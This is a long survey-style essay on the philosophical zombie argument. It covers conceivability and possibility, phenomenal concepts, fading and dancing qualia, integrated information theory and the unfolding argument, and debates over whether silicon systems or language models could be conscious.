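Sepetyi replies that people in that version might have no contact with their experiences. Seeing a table and hallucinating one can feel exactly alike, but only the person who sees it is in contact with a real table, because only then does a table help cause the experience. Likewise, a zombie that acquired inert qualia might have states that feel just like thoughts about pain but are not about any pain. This reply is natural for an interactionist dualist, who thinks that in our world experiences do cause our thoughts about them. The contradiction in Kirk's picture would then come from his assumption that inert qualia would make a zombie conscious in just the way we are, not from the idea of a zombie.

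In *The inconceivability of zombies* (2008), Kirk argues that interactionism doesn't avoid the problem. According to Sepetyi, his reason is that being in contact with an experience is part of having it, which Chalmers accepts. But this claim undermines the original argument. If awareness of a pain is part of the pain, as a polygon's angles come with its sides, the two need no causal link, and someone could be aware of an inert pain. If contact with an experience instead requires causation, adding inert qualia to a zombie doesn't provide it.

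The second option covers a pain someone feels now, but not the memory of yesterday's toothache, which needs a causal link to the toothache. It is also unavailable to dualists who hold that all awareness is physical, since a physical state can't be part of a non-physical pain. Those who also hold that experience has no effects have the most serious problem. Kirk's picture matches their view of the actual world, so they can't say that only some imaginary people lack contact with their experiences. They need to explain how an experience with no effects can be an object of thought, and Chalmers proposes that we are directly acquainted with our experiences. Kirk's argument therefore seriously damages one kind of epiphenomenalism, but it doesn't show that zombies are inconceivable.

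### Fine-tuned zombies and conscious "shombies"

*On the causal efficacy of qualia* (2025) argues against zombies on different grounds. When zombies talk about qualia, their words contain information about something absent from their world, and the paper traces this information to a very precise arrangement of microscopic physical details. This may be a reason to think zombies wildly improbable, but improbability doesn't make them contradictory. Sepetyi describes an even less likely case, in which experience has effects in our world, but a world without experience still matches ours in every movement because of an endless run of quantum flukes. He finds no incoherence in this case, though he thinks a tornado in a junkyard would be far more likely to assemble a Boeing 747.

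Another strategy is to argue that zombies are inconceivable without locating the contradiction. In *The Conceivability Wars*, Cortesi (2026) examines an argument about "shombies", physical duplicates of us that have experience although their world contains nothing non-physical. Shombies seem conceivable too, but zombies and shombies can't both be possible, because the same physical facts can't be both sufficient and insufficient for experience. So if whatever is ideally conceivable is possible, at least one of them is not ideally conceivable, however easy it is to imagine. A physicalist may suppose that it is the zombie, but a dualist can equally well suppose that it is the shombie, so this argument alone favors neither side.

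Cortesi also argues that a physicalist who calls zombies ideally inconceivable has to reject at least one of two assumptions he finds in Chalmers's argument. The first, which Cortesi finds very plausible, is that anyone who thinks of a pain by the way it feels is in a position to grasp what pain essentially is. The second is that whatever depends on more basic facts is only a redescription of them. Having to reject one of these is a drawback for the physicalist's position but does not refute it. Functionalists such as Dennett already deny that the feel of a pain reveals its nature, and other physicalists can say that experience depends on physical facts without being a mere redescription of them.

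A proof that zombies are inconceivable would not establish physicalism. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) defends idealism, the view that consciousness is more basic than matter, and agrees with physicalists that a physical duplicate of a human being could not lack experience. Physicalists say this because they think consciousness arises from the brain, whereas idealists think the brain arises from consciousness. The paper also holds that an AI could at most duplicate the functions of a conscious being, without having any experience.

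## Whether zombies could be conceivable yet impossible

Many physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. They hold that each kind of experience is identical to some physical state, as heat is identical to the motion of molecules. If pain is the firing of C-fibres, then C-fibres could not fire without pain, because nothing can exist without itself. Philosophers call such an identity necessary but a posteriori, meaning that it could not have been false but we need evidence to know it. On this view, people can imagine a zombie without reasoning badly, because they don't realise that the experience they are trying to take away is one of the physical states they have kept.

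Zombies are only partly comparable to heat and water. People who seem to imagine water that isn't H2O are imagining something possible, a world with a different substance, XYZ, in its lakes. If Kripke is right that anything that feels like pain is pain, we can't explain away zombies in the same way. A physicalist who accepts his point and rejects Russellian monism has to say that no possible world matches what people conceive when they conceive of a zombie.

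Chalmers says this would make the link between brain and experience a "strong necessity", and he argues that there are no strong necessities anywhere else. He considers more than a dozen candidates. For example, some believers hold that God exists necessarily but that reasoning alone can't prove it. If they are right, a world without God is conceivable but impossible. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, and adds that the example wouldn't help physicalists anyway, because a God who existed necessarily would still not be physical, and a non-physical experience might likewise accompany a brain state by necessity. Mathematics is a harder case for him, because there may be mathematical truths that no reasoning could establish. He replies that people can clearly imagine zombies, but nobody can clearly imagine such truths being false.

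If experience is the only exception to the rule, physicalists ought to explain why. Many look for the explanation in the concepts we use to think about experience.

### Two accounts of how we think about experience

A phenomenal concept is a concept of an experience based on what it is like to have it. A neuroscientist with a headache can think of it as "this feeling", which uses a phenomenal concept, or as activity in certain nerve cells, which uses a physical one. According to the phenomenal concept strategy, both concepts may refer to the same state, and the special nature of the phenomenal concept prevents us from seeing that they do. In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers (2006) calls this perhaps the most attractive option for a physicalist, although he thinks it fails.

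Brian Loar's version, from 1990, starts from our ability to recognise things. A walker in the desert may learn to recognise a kind of cactus as "one of those" without knowing any botany, while a botanist knows the same species by a theoretical description. Neither could work out by reasoning alone that they were thinking of the same plant. Loar holds that "this feeling" is a recognitional concept, like the walker's "one of those". But we recognise pain by the feeling, which is the pain itself, whereas the walker recognises the cactus by its look, which another plant might share. Loar can therefore agree with Kripke about pain and still be a physicalist.

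If Loar is right, we should expect zombies to be conceivable even if physicalism is true. The concept "this feeling" includes no description of nerves or what they do, so nobody could derive a contradiction from "the nerves are firing, but this feeling is absent". We should also expect an explanatory gap: physical facts will seem unable to explain why a brain state feels the way it does. Chemists can explain why H2O is clear and drinkable, and that explains water because we identify water roughly by those properties. A neuroscientist could explain everything C-fibres do without mentioning anything by which we identify "this feeling", so why their firing feels like this would still seem an open question.

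Papineau proposed a different account in 2002. To have a phenomenal concept of an experience, a person must be able to focus on the experience while having it and to recreate it in imagination at other times. The concept works like a pair of quotation marks, with the form "that state: ___", where the experience itself or an imagined version of it fills the blank. The neuroscientist's concept of C-fibres contains no pain, so even if it refers to the same state as the phenomenal concept of pain, a description of C-fibres will seem to leave the pain out. The account also explains why Mary, the scientist who has never seen colour, can't think about the experience of red in this way, because she has neither the experience nor an imagined version of it to fill the blank.

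Chalmers objects that explaining why we can conceive of something doesn't show that it is impossible. Psychologists could presumably explain why we can conceive of an animal with five horns, but nobody concludes that there couldn't be one. Physicalists can reply that they have other reasons to identify experiences with brain states, whereas nobody has a reason to think five-horned animals impossible. They need the strategy only to answer an objection to that identification. But the strategy still has to explain our situation in physical terms, and Chalmers argues that no version of it can.

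### Chalmers's dilemma

Let P again be the complete physical truth, and let C be whatever feature of our thinking the strategy uses to explain the gap, such as having recognitional or quotational concepts. Either we can conceive of P being true without C, or we can't.

If we can, then the physical facts don't explain why we have C, just as they didn't seem to explain why we have experience, and the strategy has only replaced one explanatory gap with another.

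Suppose instead that we can't. Then a zombie has C too, because it shares all our physical properties. But we know that we have experience, and a zombie has no such knowledge. Since we and the zombie both have C, C can't explain this difference.

Chalmers illustrates the second case with Mary. When she leaves her black-and-white room and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Her zombie twin leaves an identical room, becomes able to sort red things from green ones, and can think "I am in this state now". But seeing red is not like anything for the twin, so she seems to have nothing else to learn.

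He makes the same point about quotational concepts by imagining an engineer who builds a system that refers to its own internal states by including them in its thoughts. The engineer could replace one of those states with another that did the same job, and the system would not notice. It would know only that it was in "this" state, which is less than Mary knows about red. If the engineer's specification says from the start that the included state is an experience, we might expect the system to know what the state is like. But then the account assumes experience instead of explaining it in physical terms. Chalmers thinks Loar's account makes this kind of assumption.

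Carruthers and Veillet, in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, reply that zombies know just as much as we do, but about something else. If the lakes contained XYZ instead of H2O, people who said "water is refreshing" could be right, because by "water" they would mean XYZ. Similarly, a zombie's phrase "this feeling" could refer to whatever internal state prompts the zombie to use it, even though that state feels like nothing. Mary and her zombie twin would then learn equally much about different things. Chalmers answers that people who conceive of a zombie imagine a being with no inner life to know about, not one that has something else it knows just as much about. Carruthers and Veillet say that their zombies still feel nothing, and that this is what matters.

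Carruthers and Veillet also point out that Chalmers's zombie twin could conceive of a zombie twin of his own. He would think that a physical duplicate of himself might lack *this*, and he would find the same explanatory gap. He has no experience, so experience can't explain why he has these thoughts, but the way his concepts work could. They conclude that the same explanation is enough for the real Chalmers's thoughts.

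This explains well why people believe there is a gap. Chalmers wants more, because his arguments start from our knowledge that we have experience, and a belief counts as knowledge only if it is true. Carruthers and Veillet think this would require the strategy to explain experience itself, which it was never meant to do.

*In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (Balog 2012) argues that the dilemma adds nothing to the arguments against physicalism that the strategy was designed to answer. On Balog's own account, which is close to Papineau's, a thought about a pain one is having now is partly made of that pain, whereas a thought about water can consist of any neural activity with the right connections to water. She thinks this explains how we can know our pains so directly even if they are physical.

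A physicalist who accepts such an account can allow that nobody could deduce from physics that certain thoughts contain feelings. The account predicts this, since "feeling" is a phenomenal concept. Chalmers thinks accepting such a gap is the most reasonable response for physicalists, but that it makes the strategy useless as a defence, because physicalists who can accept an unexplained gap about concepts could have accepted the original gap about experience. Balog herself thinks that the zombie argument doesn't oblige anyone to give up physicalism, but that the strategy doesn't oblige anyone to give up the zombie argument either.

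### Turning conceivability against itself

Balog also argues directly against the principle that whatever is conceivable is possible. The strategy seems to describe, without contradiction, a purely physical world in which people can conceive of zombies although zombies are impossible. If so, we can conceive of the principle being false. But the principle is supposed to be knowable by reasoning alone, so its falsity should be inconceivable. Balog concludes that the principle is false. Chalmers answers arguments of this kind by denying that an ideal reasoner could conceive of the principle being false.

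Frankish (2007), in *The anti-zombie argument*, uses the principle to argue for physicalism. His anti-zombies are what the philosopher Richard Brown calls "shombies", physical duplicates of us who have our experiences in a purely physical world. The argument copies the zombie argument:

1. Anti-zombies are conceivable.
2. If anti-zombies are conceivable, they are metaphysically possible.
3. If anti-zombies are metaphysically possible, experience is physical.
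4. So experience is physical.

The third step moves from what is possible to what is actual. It can do so because, if an anti-zombie's physical make-up is enough to guarantee its experiences, the same make-up is enough in us. Frankish wants to show that the principle leads to opposite conclusions, and that physicalists who find both zombies and anti-zombies conceivable should reject it. He doesn't expect the argument to convert dualists.

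Chalmers denies that anti-zombies are conceivable by the strict standard. He had said much the same about an earlier argument by Peter Marton and Scott Sturgeon, which starts from the conceivability of physicalism. Many people find it very hard to imagine how experience could be a physical process, and if the principle is true and zombies are conceivable, physicalism can't be ideally conceivable. Frankish responds that a physicalist could reverse this reasoning to rule out zombies. He also thinks the difficulty of imagining physicalism is irrelevant. It is harder to imagine that Ronald Reagan and Freddie Mercury were the same person than that they were two people, but reasoning alone rules out neither.

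Campbell, Copeland and Deng, in *The Inconceivable Popularity of Conceivability Arguments*, extend this objection to every argument of the same form. For example, some philosophers define God as a being who exists necessarily. They argue that God's existence is conceivable and therefore possible, and that a necessary being who is possible must exist. But someone could also conceive that there is no God, and conclude in the same way that God doesn't exist. The paper calls this a mirror argument.

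To reject the mirror argument, believers would have to find a contradiction in the idea that there is no God. But that contradiction would itself prove God's existence, so they would no longer need the argument from conceivability. Campbell and colleagues compare them to a burglar who finds a window latched, breaks down the door, unlatches the window from inside, and goes back out to climb in through it. They argue that partial confidence doesn't help either. A dualist who is 70% confident that anti-zombies are contradictory should be 70% confident that the zombie argument is unnecessary, and 30% confident that nobody can defend it against its mirror.

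Chalmers's reply about anti-zombies would also work here, and he treats the case of God similarly. He finds it much easier to conceive that there is no God than that a God exists necessarily, and thinks the second idea fails on reflection. This is reasonable, because conflicting intuitions cancel out only if they are equally well supported. Chalmers also supports the conceivability of zombies with other arguments, such as his argument that physics describes only structure and change. But a physicalist can accept that argument and still say that the link between brain and experience is necessary but knowable only a posteriori. To rule this out, Chalmers needs the principle that whatever is conceivable is possible, which these critics doubt.

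Unlike these critics, Brown is willing to grant the principle, but he objects in *The Conceivability of Shombies* that nobody knows whether zombies are *ideally* conceivable. Some people find zombies conceivable and others find shombies conceivable, and he suspects that their intuitions follow the theories they already hold. He would rather study the brain, since chemists discovered what water is by experiment, even if someone could in principle have deduced it. Chalmers's general answer to such doubts is that we can often tell what an ideal reasoner would find. Brown's proposal also faces the difficulty that a zombie would give the same results as we do in every experiment. Neuroscience might make physicalism the simpler theory, but it could not exclude a dualist law that connects brain states with experiences.

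In an earlier paper, Balog imagined zombie philosophers who make the zombie argument in the same words we do. Physicalism is true in their world, so their conclusion is false, and one of their premises must be false too. Balog argued that if our premises were true, theirs would be as well, so one of ours must be false. Chalmers replies that the argument has an unstated premise, that someone has experience, which is true when we say it and false when a zombie says it. He thinks that if two zombies disagreed about whether anyone was conscious, the one who said "nobody is" would be right. Balog thinks that a zombie's word "consciousness" would refer to one of its brain states, so the other zombie would be right. We can't settle this by asking zombies what they mean, because they would give the same answers as we do.

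### A conditional meaning for "experience"

John Hawthorne and David Braddon-Mitchell independently suggested that "experience" has a conditional meaning. The word refers to suitable non-physical properties if our world contains them, and otherwise to the physical states that play the same role. We can't tell by reasoning alone which kind of world we live in, so we can conceive that zombies might be possible. But if our world is purely physical, zombies are impossible. Braddon-Mitchell supports this analysis by imagining an oracle who tells us that everything is physical. In that case, he argues, we would conclude that experience is physical, not that we had never had any. Chalmers agrees that we would react this way, but says this is because we are more certain that we have experiences than we are of any theory about them. He attributes this certainty to having experiences, not to the meaning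 of a word. Majeed's *A Priori Conditionals and the Conceivability of Zombies* defends the analysis against Chalmers and distinguishes two ways of using it against the zombie argument.

### How philosophers divide

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which Chalmers ran with David Bourget, asked philosophers whether zombies are inconceivable, conceivable but not metaphysically possible, or metaphysically possible. The whole survey had 1,785 respondents from all areas of philosophy. About 37% of those who answered this question accepted or leaned towards "conceivable but not possible", 24% towards "metaphysically possible" and 16% towards "inconceivable". The rest gave other answers, such as that they were undecided or found the question unclear. Bourget and Chalmers found almost the same division in 2009.

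## Whether a functional duplicate built differently could lack experience

The outcome of the zombie argument does not settle whether a silicon copy of a person could have experience. Physicalists who tie experience to the chemistry of nerve cells can deny that the copy feels anything. A dualist may hold, as Chalmers does, that zombies are possible but that the silicon copy does feel pain, because the actual laws of nature tie experience to how a system's parts affect one another, whatever the parts are made of.

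### Absent qualia

A system has "absent qualia" if it has the functional organisation of a conscious being but no experience. Block argued that such systems could exist, since it seems bizarre to suppose that the population of China, organised like a brain, would have a group mind. John Searle made the same point with water pipes and wind machines.

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, replies that it seems just as odd for a hundred billion neurons to produce experience, yet they do. Even if the example shows that absent qualia are conceivable, it gives little evidence about what the actual laws of nature allow.

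Sydney Shoemaker argued in "Functionalism and Qualia" (1975) that absent qualia are impossible. Suppose someone could be in a state that worked exactly like pain but felt like nothing. It would have all the effects of pain, including the belief that one is in pain. People would then believe they were in pain whether or not they felt anything, so nobody could know by introspection that their own pains were real. But people do know this, so Shoemaker concluded that such a state is impossible.

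Block, in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, answers a similar objection by comparing two computers that perform the same computations, one with electricity and the other with fluid under pressure. The fluid has a causal role in the hydraulic computer, even though the electronic one runs without any. Similarly, the feeling of pain may cause a person's belief that they are in pain, while something else causes the same belief in a duplicate. This shows that absent qualia would not prevent our own feelings from having effects. It is less clear whether we could still know that we have those feelings, since the duplicate would be just as confident. The answer depends on whether a belief with the right cause can count as knowledge when a being without the pain would have held it too.

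### Block's harder problem

Block thinks that we may have no way of finding out whether a functional duplicate has experience. Block's example is Commander Data, an android in the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. Block stipulates that Data's inner states have all the causes and effects that common sense attributes to ours, so damage puts Data in a state that makes him complain and avoid the cause. But Data's hardware has no more in common with a human brain than a toaster does.

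Data's resemblance to us is some reason to think that Data is conscious. Block argues that a discovery about the hardware could cancel this reason. For example, we would be less confident that a duplicate felt pain if the state playing the role of pain in it turned out to be one that, in us, regulates the pituitary gland without our feeling anything. Block describes Data so as to exclude such discoveries, which leaves only the fact that the hardware is different, and that is not enough to justify believing that Data feels nothing. Block concludes that we have no good grounds for either belief and cannot even say what such grounds would look like.

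More neuroscience might not help, because the science of consciousness has to start from human beings and animals with similar brains. Suppose that scientists found a certain electrical rhythm in the brain whenever people had experiences, and that Data lacked it. There would be at least three hypotheses:

- Experience is the rhythm, so Data has none.
- Experience is either the rhythm or whatever does the same job in Data.
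- Experience is the organisation that Data shares with us.

Scientists accept that water is H2O because this explains things such as why ice floats. Block doubts that anything could support the either-or hypothesis in this way. Molten glass hardens without forming crystals, but nobody therefore defines freezing as "forming crystals or doing what glass does". The hypothesis about shared organisation has a different problem. If psychologists discovered that pain makes sounds seem higher in pitch, the role common sense gives to pain would not explain why. So only the first hypothesis could gain much support from evidence, but this doesn't show that the other two are false.

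Brian McLaughlin objected that physical likeness matters more than functional likeness. We think babies have experience because their bodies are like ours, although they function very differently from adults. A robot that functioned just like a baby would convince us much less easily. Block agrees that physical likeness is a large part of our reason for believing in other minds, but thinks that similar behaviour might still come from similar experience in a being with different hardware. A functionalist like Dennett would say that there is no mystery about Data. Block accepts that a functionalist can treat the harder problem as a reason to reject the picture of experience that gives rise to it.

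### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers thinks we can make progress by considering duplicates that resemble us more closely than Data does. These have a part for each of a person's neurons, and each part affects the others just as the corresponding neuron does. According to his principle of organisational invariance, any such duplicate of a conscious being has exactly the same kind of experience.

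Chalmers argues for this by supposing that it is false and that a silicon duplicate called Robot feels nothing. He then imagines a person with a throbbing headache at a basketball game, among shouting fans and players in bright red and yellow. Surgeons replace the person's neurons one at a time with chips that receive and send the same signals, until the whole brain is silicon and the person has become a copy of Robot. The person's behaviour never changes. Experience is vivid at the start and absent at the end, so it must either vanish suddenly or fade.

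If experience vanishes suddenly, replacing a single neuron could remove a whole field of vivid experience, and putting the neuron back could restore it. Chalmers finds this implausible because no known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump.

If experience fades along the series, someone in the middle, whom Chalmers calls Joe, sees pale pink where the original person saw bright red and feels a slight twinge instead of a headache. Joe still raves about the bright uniforms and complains of a headache. He is attentive and reasonable but wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. In ordinary cases of fading, such as falling asleep, people's abilities fade along with their experience. Chalmers concludes that Joe's experience has probably not faded, and that Robot is probably conscious too.

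Searle had imagined a similar operation in which the patient does notice that he is going blind. He wants to cry out, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could correspond to this horrified thought, because the chips do the work of the neurons they replaced and the remaining neurons function as before. The patient could think something new only if thoughts did not depend on brain activity.

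The fading argument does not rule out that Robot has experiences of a different kind, such as seeing blue where the person saw red. To exclude this, Chalmers divides the series into ten stages. If the experience at the end is very different from the experience at the start, at least two neighbouring stages must differ noticeably. In that case, replacing some part of the brain, no more than a tenth of it, with silicon must noticeably change the experience.

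Now suppose that surgeons install the silicon version of that part in the person's head as a backup, with a switch between the two. By flipping the switch, they could make an apple look red, then blue, then red again. Even while staring at the apple, the person would notice nothing, because the brain's organisation stays the same. Chalmers called this "dancing qualia" and thought it even harder to believe than Joe's case. Mogensen (2025) reports in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers now considers the fading argument the stronger of the two. Chalmers also admits that the dancing argument has some gaps. For example, it allows duplicates whose experiences differ from ours by less than anyone could notice.

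If the arguments work, they apply to more than silicon. They would also imply that Block's population of China has experience, because surgeons could in principle replace the neurons with people carrying radios.

Chalmers can still think zombies are metaphysically possible, because his arguments concern only what happens under the actual laws of nature. He grants that Joe's situation involves no contradiction and argues only that it is very unlikely. The arguments also start from the fact that brains like ours have experience, which we know from our own case and not by reasoning alone. In a world with different laws, a physical duplicate of you might have had no experience to begin with, and so none to fade as surgeons replaced its neurons.

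The principle does not imply that anyone could build a silicon duplicate. If no chip can do everything a neuron does, there are no silicon brains for the principle to apply to. It also doesn't apply to a machine that talks as people do but is organised differently inside, so it doesn't settle whether Commander Data or today's chatbots have experience.

### Whether Joe could be wrong about his experience

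Some people are badly wrong about their own experience. Patients with Anton syndrome, for example, are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that these patients' reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's works perfectly. Mogensen reports Block's 2023 answer that Joe's introspection also seems impaired, because it keeps giving the wrong results. We can call Joe healthy only if being healthy just means functioning as a healthy person does, and that assumes too much in this debate.

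This strong objection does not depend on any special theory of consciousness. Chalmers relies on the observation that reasonable people are usually right about what they experience, but everyone we have observed has an ordinary brain. Anyone who thinks Robot is unconscious already thinks Robot's sincere-sounding reports are false. Joe's reports come from a process with the same organisation, and the fact that he has some experience left does not obviously make them reliable.

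Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, makes a similar objection to the dancing qualia argument. If the rest of the brain receives the same signals before and after the surgeons flip the switch, it would not be absurd for introspection to miss the change. Chalmers thinks this would lead to scepticism about ordinary life, because the molecules in our neurons are always being replaced and our experiences might be changing right now without our noticing. Someone who ties experience to living tissue can reply that replacing a neuron's molecules with similar ones changes much less than replacing the neuron with a chip.

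Mogensen avoids saying that Joe is wrong about anything. If the experience of watching the game is a single pattern of activity across the whole brain, and it has to be brain activity, then it becomes unclear whether the pattern still qualifies as chips replace the neurons. It would likewise become unclear whether a statue was bronze if someone gradually replaced the bronze with gold. For someone in Joe's position, there would be no fact about whether he still had the original vivid experience, though he would definitely have no other. So he would never be definitely conscious and mistake a pale experience for a bright one.

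This reply requires consciousness to have borderline cases, which Chalmers finds hard to believe. It also requires experience to depend on the whole pattern. Otherwise surgeons could replace only the neurons that handle vision, and the patient could still hear but would not notice that he had lost visual experience. Both assumptions are debatable but not outlandish, so a person who believes that experience requires a biological brain can accept them and resist the fading argument.

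### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, ties experience to the pattern of cause and effect inside a system. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (Hanson and Walker, 2019) explains that the theory starts from features that every experience seems to have. Each experience is one of many possible experiences, forms a unified whole, and has parts that do not belong to any other experience at the same time. The theory then describes what a physical system would need in order to have matching features.

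Phi is a number that measures how far a system forms a unified whole. Roughly, one calculates it by finding the cut into two parts that least changes how the system's states depend on one another, and measuring that change. If a cut changes nothing, Phi is zero. According to IIT, a system with zero Phi has no experience as a whole, and higher values mean more consciousness. In support of the theory, researchers have found that a practical stand-in for Phi is low in people in a coma and high in people who are awake.

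Each cut blocks signals in one direction only. In a feedforward system, signals travel from earlier parts to later ones and never return, so a cut that blocks backward signals changes nothing. Such a system therefore has a Phi of zero, however clever its behaviour. A recurrent system, in which signals travel in loops, can have a higher Phi.

### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, object that recurrent and feedforward systems can behave identically. A small network with two units, A and B, both initially off, illustrates this. At each step, B copies A's previous state. A turns on if either B was on at the previous step or the current input is on, but not both. The output is A's state. Since A and B affect each other, the network is recurrent and has a Phi above zero.

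We unfold the network by replacing the loop with a row of three units. Unit 1 copies the current input, and unit 2 copies the previous state of unit 1. Unit 3 follows the same rule as A, but uses the previous state of unit 2 instead of B. The output is the state of unit 3. The table shows both networks receiving the same inputs.

| Step | Input | B | A (output) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 (output) |
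|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | off | on | on | off | on |
| 2 | off | on | off | off | on | off |
| 3 | off | off | on | off | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | on | on | off | on |

The loop and the row of three produce the same outputs for the first four steps, whatever the inputs, but the row's Phi is zero because its signals only move forward. At the fifth step the outputs can differ, because the loop still carries a trace of the first input and the row has lost it. A longer row would fix this, which is why unfolded networks usually need many more units than the originals.

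In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculated the exact integrated information of a similar pair, finding 0.28 bits in a recurrent network of four units and none in its feedforward twin. They proved that every recurrent network has such a twin for any chosen number of steps. Watching the inputs and outputs over those steps would never distinguish the two, but recording a single unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

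Doerig and colleagues argue from four premises:

1. Scientists test theories of consciousness with physical measurements that rely on people's reports of their experiences.
2. For any recurrent system, there are feedforward systems with the same inputs and outputs, and the reverse is also true.
3. No experiment can distinguish two such systems without looking inside them.
4. Scientists cannot assume in advance that something inside a system indicates experience, because that is what they are trying to find out.

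Suppose surgeons replaced the parts of someone's brain that process sound with a feedforward implant that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain. The person would still say the rain sounded like music. If the person's hearing is still conscious, IIT is false. If defenders of IIT insist that it isn't, no report could count for or against the theory. Engineers could also add a part with an enormous Phi to any network and cancel its effect on the output. They could build a network that reported seeing a cat while, according to IIT, it was smelling ham.

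Unlike zombies, unfolded networks are certainly possible. They also pose a problem for fewer theories. On a theory that explains consciousness by the wide broadcasting of information in the brain, an unfolded network that still broadcasts information can be conscious. But an unfolded network is not a functional duplicate, because its internal organisation is different, so Chalmers's principle doesn't imply that it has experience. According to IIT, a brain of chips might be conscious if the chips affected one another as neurons do, but an ordinary computer running a simulation of the brain could not be, because its circuits have a quite different pattern of cause and effect.

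### How defenders of IIT reply

Defenders of IIT accepted the existence of such twins before Doerig and colleagues wrote. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere*, say that a feedforward system that behaved just like a human being would be a "perfect" zombie, though it would duplicate only the human's behaviour. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three small systems that count coins in exactly the same way but have different values of Phi. IIT's defenders see no contradiction here because the theory explains what a system is like from the inside, not what it does.

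They also think evidence from inside the brain is legitimate. *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) summarises a defence on which scientists may use what they know about human brains when they compare a person with a sealed box. This seems reasonable, since scientists could test IIT on people who are asleep, anaesthetised or injured and then apply it to machines, much as astronomers apply physics tested on Earth to distant stars. But in human brains, Phi varies together with what the brain does with its loops. Doerig and colleagues suggest that brains have loops because these fit more processing into a skull. If so, Phi could rise and fall with consciousness in people even if consciousness does not consist in Phi.

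Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, add that IIT makes experience epiphenomenal, because people would report the same things whatever their Phi. Block's two computers count against this, since loops may cause a human being's reports even though a long row of units would produce the same words in a machine. Their observation that IIT starts from what people say about their experience is harder to answer. A feedforward twin would describe its experience as a unified whole just as sincerely, so defenders of IIT need to explain why our descriptions are better evidence than the twin's.

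Hanson and Walker show that certain recurrent systems have feedforward twins of the same size. This is evidence against the idea that Phi measures some kind of efficiency, which one might suspect because unfolded networks are often larger than the originals. For example, two units might cycle through the states 00, 01, 11 and 10, where each digit stands for one unit. The next state of each unit depends on the other, so there is a loop. If they cycle through 00, 01, 10 and 11 instead, the second unit switches at every step and the first unit never affects it. Both systems go through four states in a fixed order, and relabelling the states turns one system into the other.

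Hanson and Walker conclude that Phi depends on an arbitrary choice of labels. A defender of IIT can reply that the digits stand for real units with different wiring, and that the theory is about wiring. But it is hard to see why this difference in wiring should decide whether there is any experience.

### Hoel's argument about language models

Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, turns the unfolding argument into a general test for theories of consciousness. Scientists test such a theory by comparing what it predicts from a system's inner workings with what they infer from the system's behaviour. Suppose they swap the system for another that behaves identically but works differently. If the theory's prediction changes, it no longer matches what they infer from the behaviour, and Hoel counts the theory as refuted. If a theory's predictions could never change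 without a change in behaviour, no experiment could refute it, and Hoel calls it trivial.

Hoel argues that this is a problem for functionalists too. Every computation has a shortest program that performs it, even if nobody knows how to find it, and scientists could in principle replace a system's program with that one. A theory that depends on how the original program worked would then make a different prediction about experience and so be refuted. If a theory made the same prediction for every such program, it would depend only on inputs and outputs and so be trivial.

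According to Hoel, this argument applies especially to large language models because they are close to very simple substitutes, such as a table that lists an output for every input. No non-trivial theory could count such a table as conscious. So no testable and non-trivial theory could count the models as conscious, and Hoel concludes that they are not. The argument may not apply to humans because they never stop learning, and a fixed network cannot substitute for a brain that keeps changing. A language model's connections, by contrast, stay fixed once it is in use.

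The conclusion goes further than the argument supports. Even if no testable theory could count a system as conscious, the system might be conscious without anyone being able to find out, and Block thinks this may be true of Commander Data. Hoel has to assume that some testable theory covers every case. If the argument is right, the table's reports also refute any theory that denies that the table has experience, although hardly anyone would trust those reports. It is also doubtful that learning exempts human beings from the argument, because a table with an entry for every possible history of inputs, instead of every single input, could reproduce what a learner does over a lifetime.

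### Biological and idealist views

Searle held that running the right program is not enough for a mind, and that a machine would also need the causal powers of a brain. He saw no more reason to expect a simulated brain to feel anything than to expect a simulated storm to get things wet. He was confident that water pipes lacked the necessary powers but thought it an open question whether silicon chips had them.

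The main weakness of this view is that Searle never identified the powers that matter. A chip that replaces a neuron has the neuron's power to affect other neurons, so he must have had some other power in mind. He said experiments would have to determine which materials have that power, but Block points out that nobody knows how to test this. The comparison with simulated storms, which get nothing wet, is also inconclusive, because a simulated calculator really adds. We would need to know whether experience is more like getting wet or like adding.

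The neuroscientist Anil Seth has recently defended a view called biological naturalism. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (Bekkers and Ciaunica, 2026) describes it as tying consciousness to the precariousness of life, the constant work a body does to stay alive. The paper also cites Seth for the idea that we cannot separate what a neuron does from its metabolism. If that is right, a chip could never fully replace a neuron, so there could be no silicon duplicates and the view would not conflict with Chalmers's principle. To show that a duplicate would feel nothing, Seth would need a reason to think that metabolism matters to consciousness apart from its role in what neurons do. Every creature we know to be conscious is alive, which is suggestive, but every one also has a nervous system, and we cannot tell from this evidence which of the two matters.

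Bekkers and Ciaunica reach a similar conclusion from idealism. They compare reality to an ocean of experience and each conscious subject to a whirlpool in it. A subject, like a whirlpool, has to stay distinct from what surrounds it, and they think autopoiesis is the only physical process that can achieve this. In autopoiesis, a system continually produces its own parts and boundary, as a living cell does. A computer does not make its own parts, and they argue that it has no natural boundary separating it from the power grid. However well it imitated a person, they would call it a functional zombie. They do not object to silicon itself, since they allow that a machine that produced and maintained itself as cells do might be a subject.

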